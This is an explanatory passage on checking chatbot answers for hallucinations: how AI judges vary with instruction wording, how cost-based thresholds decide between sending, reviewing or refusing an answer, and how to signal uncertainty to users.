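Another model can make the comparison by reading the question, the answer and any sources, then giving a verdict. *HalluScan* (2026) points out that this checker can also hallucinate and that it adds to the cost. Even a checker from another company may share the first model's misconceptions.

The wording of the checker's instructions can matter more than which model the operator picks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person grade 900 answers, of which 499 were correct and 401 contained a factual error. They gave AI judges the same answers with short reference answers. One instruction told the judge to look for anything the reference didn't support. Another told it to look for contradictions and false claims, and to accept true details that the reference left out.

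| Judge and instruction | Correct answers marked wrong (of 499) | Errors missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, supported by the reference | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factually correct | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, supported by the reference | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factually correct | 54 | 58 |

With the first instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the correct answers, mostly because they included more than the reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same instruction less strictly. This result is also a counterpoint to *The Illusion of Progress*, because replacing ROUGE with an AI judge can bring back the same bias against long answers.

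A chatbot that must keep to the shop's policies needs the strict instruction, because a true fact about other shops' return periods could still mislead a customer. A general assistant needs the second. These judges were given a reference answer, whereas a checker in daily use has at best a retrieved passage, so Valjakka and colleagues' figures are probably optimistic for everyday checking.

### Choosing when to answer, refuse or ask a person

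No detector can say how cautious the shop should be. That depends on what each outcome costs.

In an invented example, the shop estimates that a wrong answer costs it £40 in refunds and complaints, and that a refusal costs it £5 because the customer has to phone. If an answer has a probability p of being right, sending it costs £40 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the £5 cost of refusing when p is above 0.875. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold. Compared with a refusal, a right answer saves £5 and a wrong one costs an extra £35, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 35/5 = 7, and t/(1 − t) is 7 when t = 0.875.

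Suppose staff can check a draft answer for £2. The customer gets the draft if it is right and a refusal if it is wrong. Assuming that staff catch every error, the average cost of a review is £2 + £5 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the draft is right and £5 is the cost of a refusal.

| Chance the answer is right | Send it | Review it | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | £0.80 | £2.10 | £5.00 | Send |
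| 90% | £4.00 | £2.50 | £5.00 | Review |
| 30% | £28.00 | £5.50 | £5.00 | Refuse |

With these costs, the shop should send answers that are more than about 94% likely to be right, refuse when the chance is below 40%, and have staff review everything in between. Having reviewers raises the threshold for sending an answer unchecked from 87.5% to 94%, because reviewing an answer in that range costs less than risking an error.

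Nobody knows p, and an entropy of 0.95 or a probe score of 0.8 isn't a probability of being wrong. The shop can avoid the problem by running the detector on answers that staff have already graded and adding up the costs for each cutoff. Suppose staff review whatever the detector flags, and they have graded 400 answers and found 20 wrong. A high cutoff flags 12 of the wrong answers and 40 right ones, while a lower cutoff flags 16 and 120.

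| Rule | Wrong answers sent | Answers reviewed | Total cost | Total if a wrong answer costs £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | £800 | £2,000 |
| High cutoff | 8 | 52 | £484 | £964 |
| Low cutoff | 4 | 136 | £512 | £752 |
| Review everything | 0 | 400 | £900 | £900 |

At £40 per wrong answer, the high cutoff is only £28 cheaper, and with just 20 errors that difference could easily be luck. At £100, the low cutoff is clearly better, although the detector hasn't changed. The shop should estimate the final costs on a fresh set of answers, since the cutoff that looks best on one sample will usually look a little worse on the next.

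A single cutoff may not suit every question. A wrong opening time wastes an afternoon, while wrong advice about a kettle with a damaged cable could injure someone. The operator can send all safety questions to staff and use the detector for the rest.

### Showing doubt to the user

Some doubtful answers will still reach users, and Sadi and colleagues found that most carry no warning in their wording. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help users tell which answers are doubtful, because it appears under every answer.

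A useful warning identifies which part of the answer is in doubt. If a chatbot says "The returns page gives 30 days, but I found no rule for used kettles," the customer knows what to rely on and what to ask staff about. The chatbot can also give a less precise answer that it has better grounds for. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the model is sure only of the season, "Sometime in autumn" is more honest than the exact date and more helpful than a refusal.

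If a chatbot shows a percentage such as "80% sure", about 80 of every 100 answers with that label should be right. The operator has to check this against graded answers before showing the percentage. A figure that the model writes when asked how sure it is may fail this check.

Another option is to highlight doubtful words, as Obeso and colleagues do in their examples. But if three quarters of the highlighted names and dates are correct, as in the calculation above, users may soon learn to ignore the highlights. Highlighting would be more useful to a lawyer who has to check every citation anyway than to a customer who wants one date.

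People may not read an answer carefully enough for a warning to work. Oliveira and colleagues found that people can miss errors in well-written text. This is only indirect evidence about warnings, but it suggests that a weak warning at the end of a polished answer will have little effect, so the chatbot should express doubt before the claim it concerns.

The operator can test a warning by showing the same answers to two groups of users, one with the warning and one without. Suppose users without the warning accept 80 of 100 right answers and 70 of 100 wrong ones. If users with the warning accept 75 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the warning is helping them tell the two apart. If they accept 50 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the warning stops many wrong answers from misleading people, but it also makes them reject 30 right answers they would otherwise have used.
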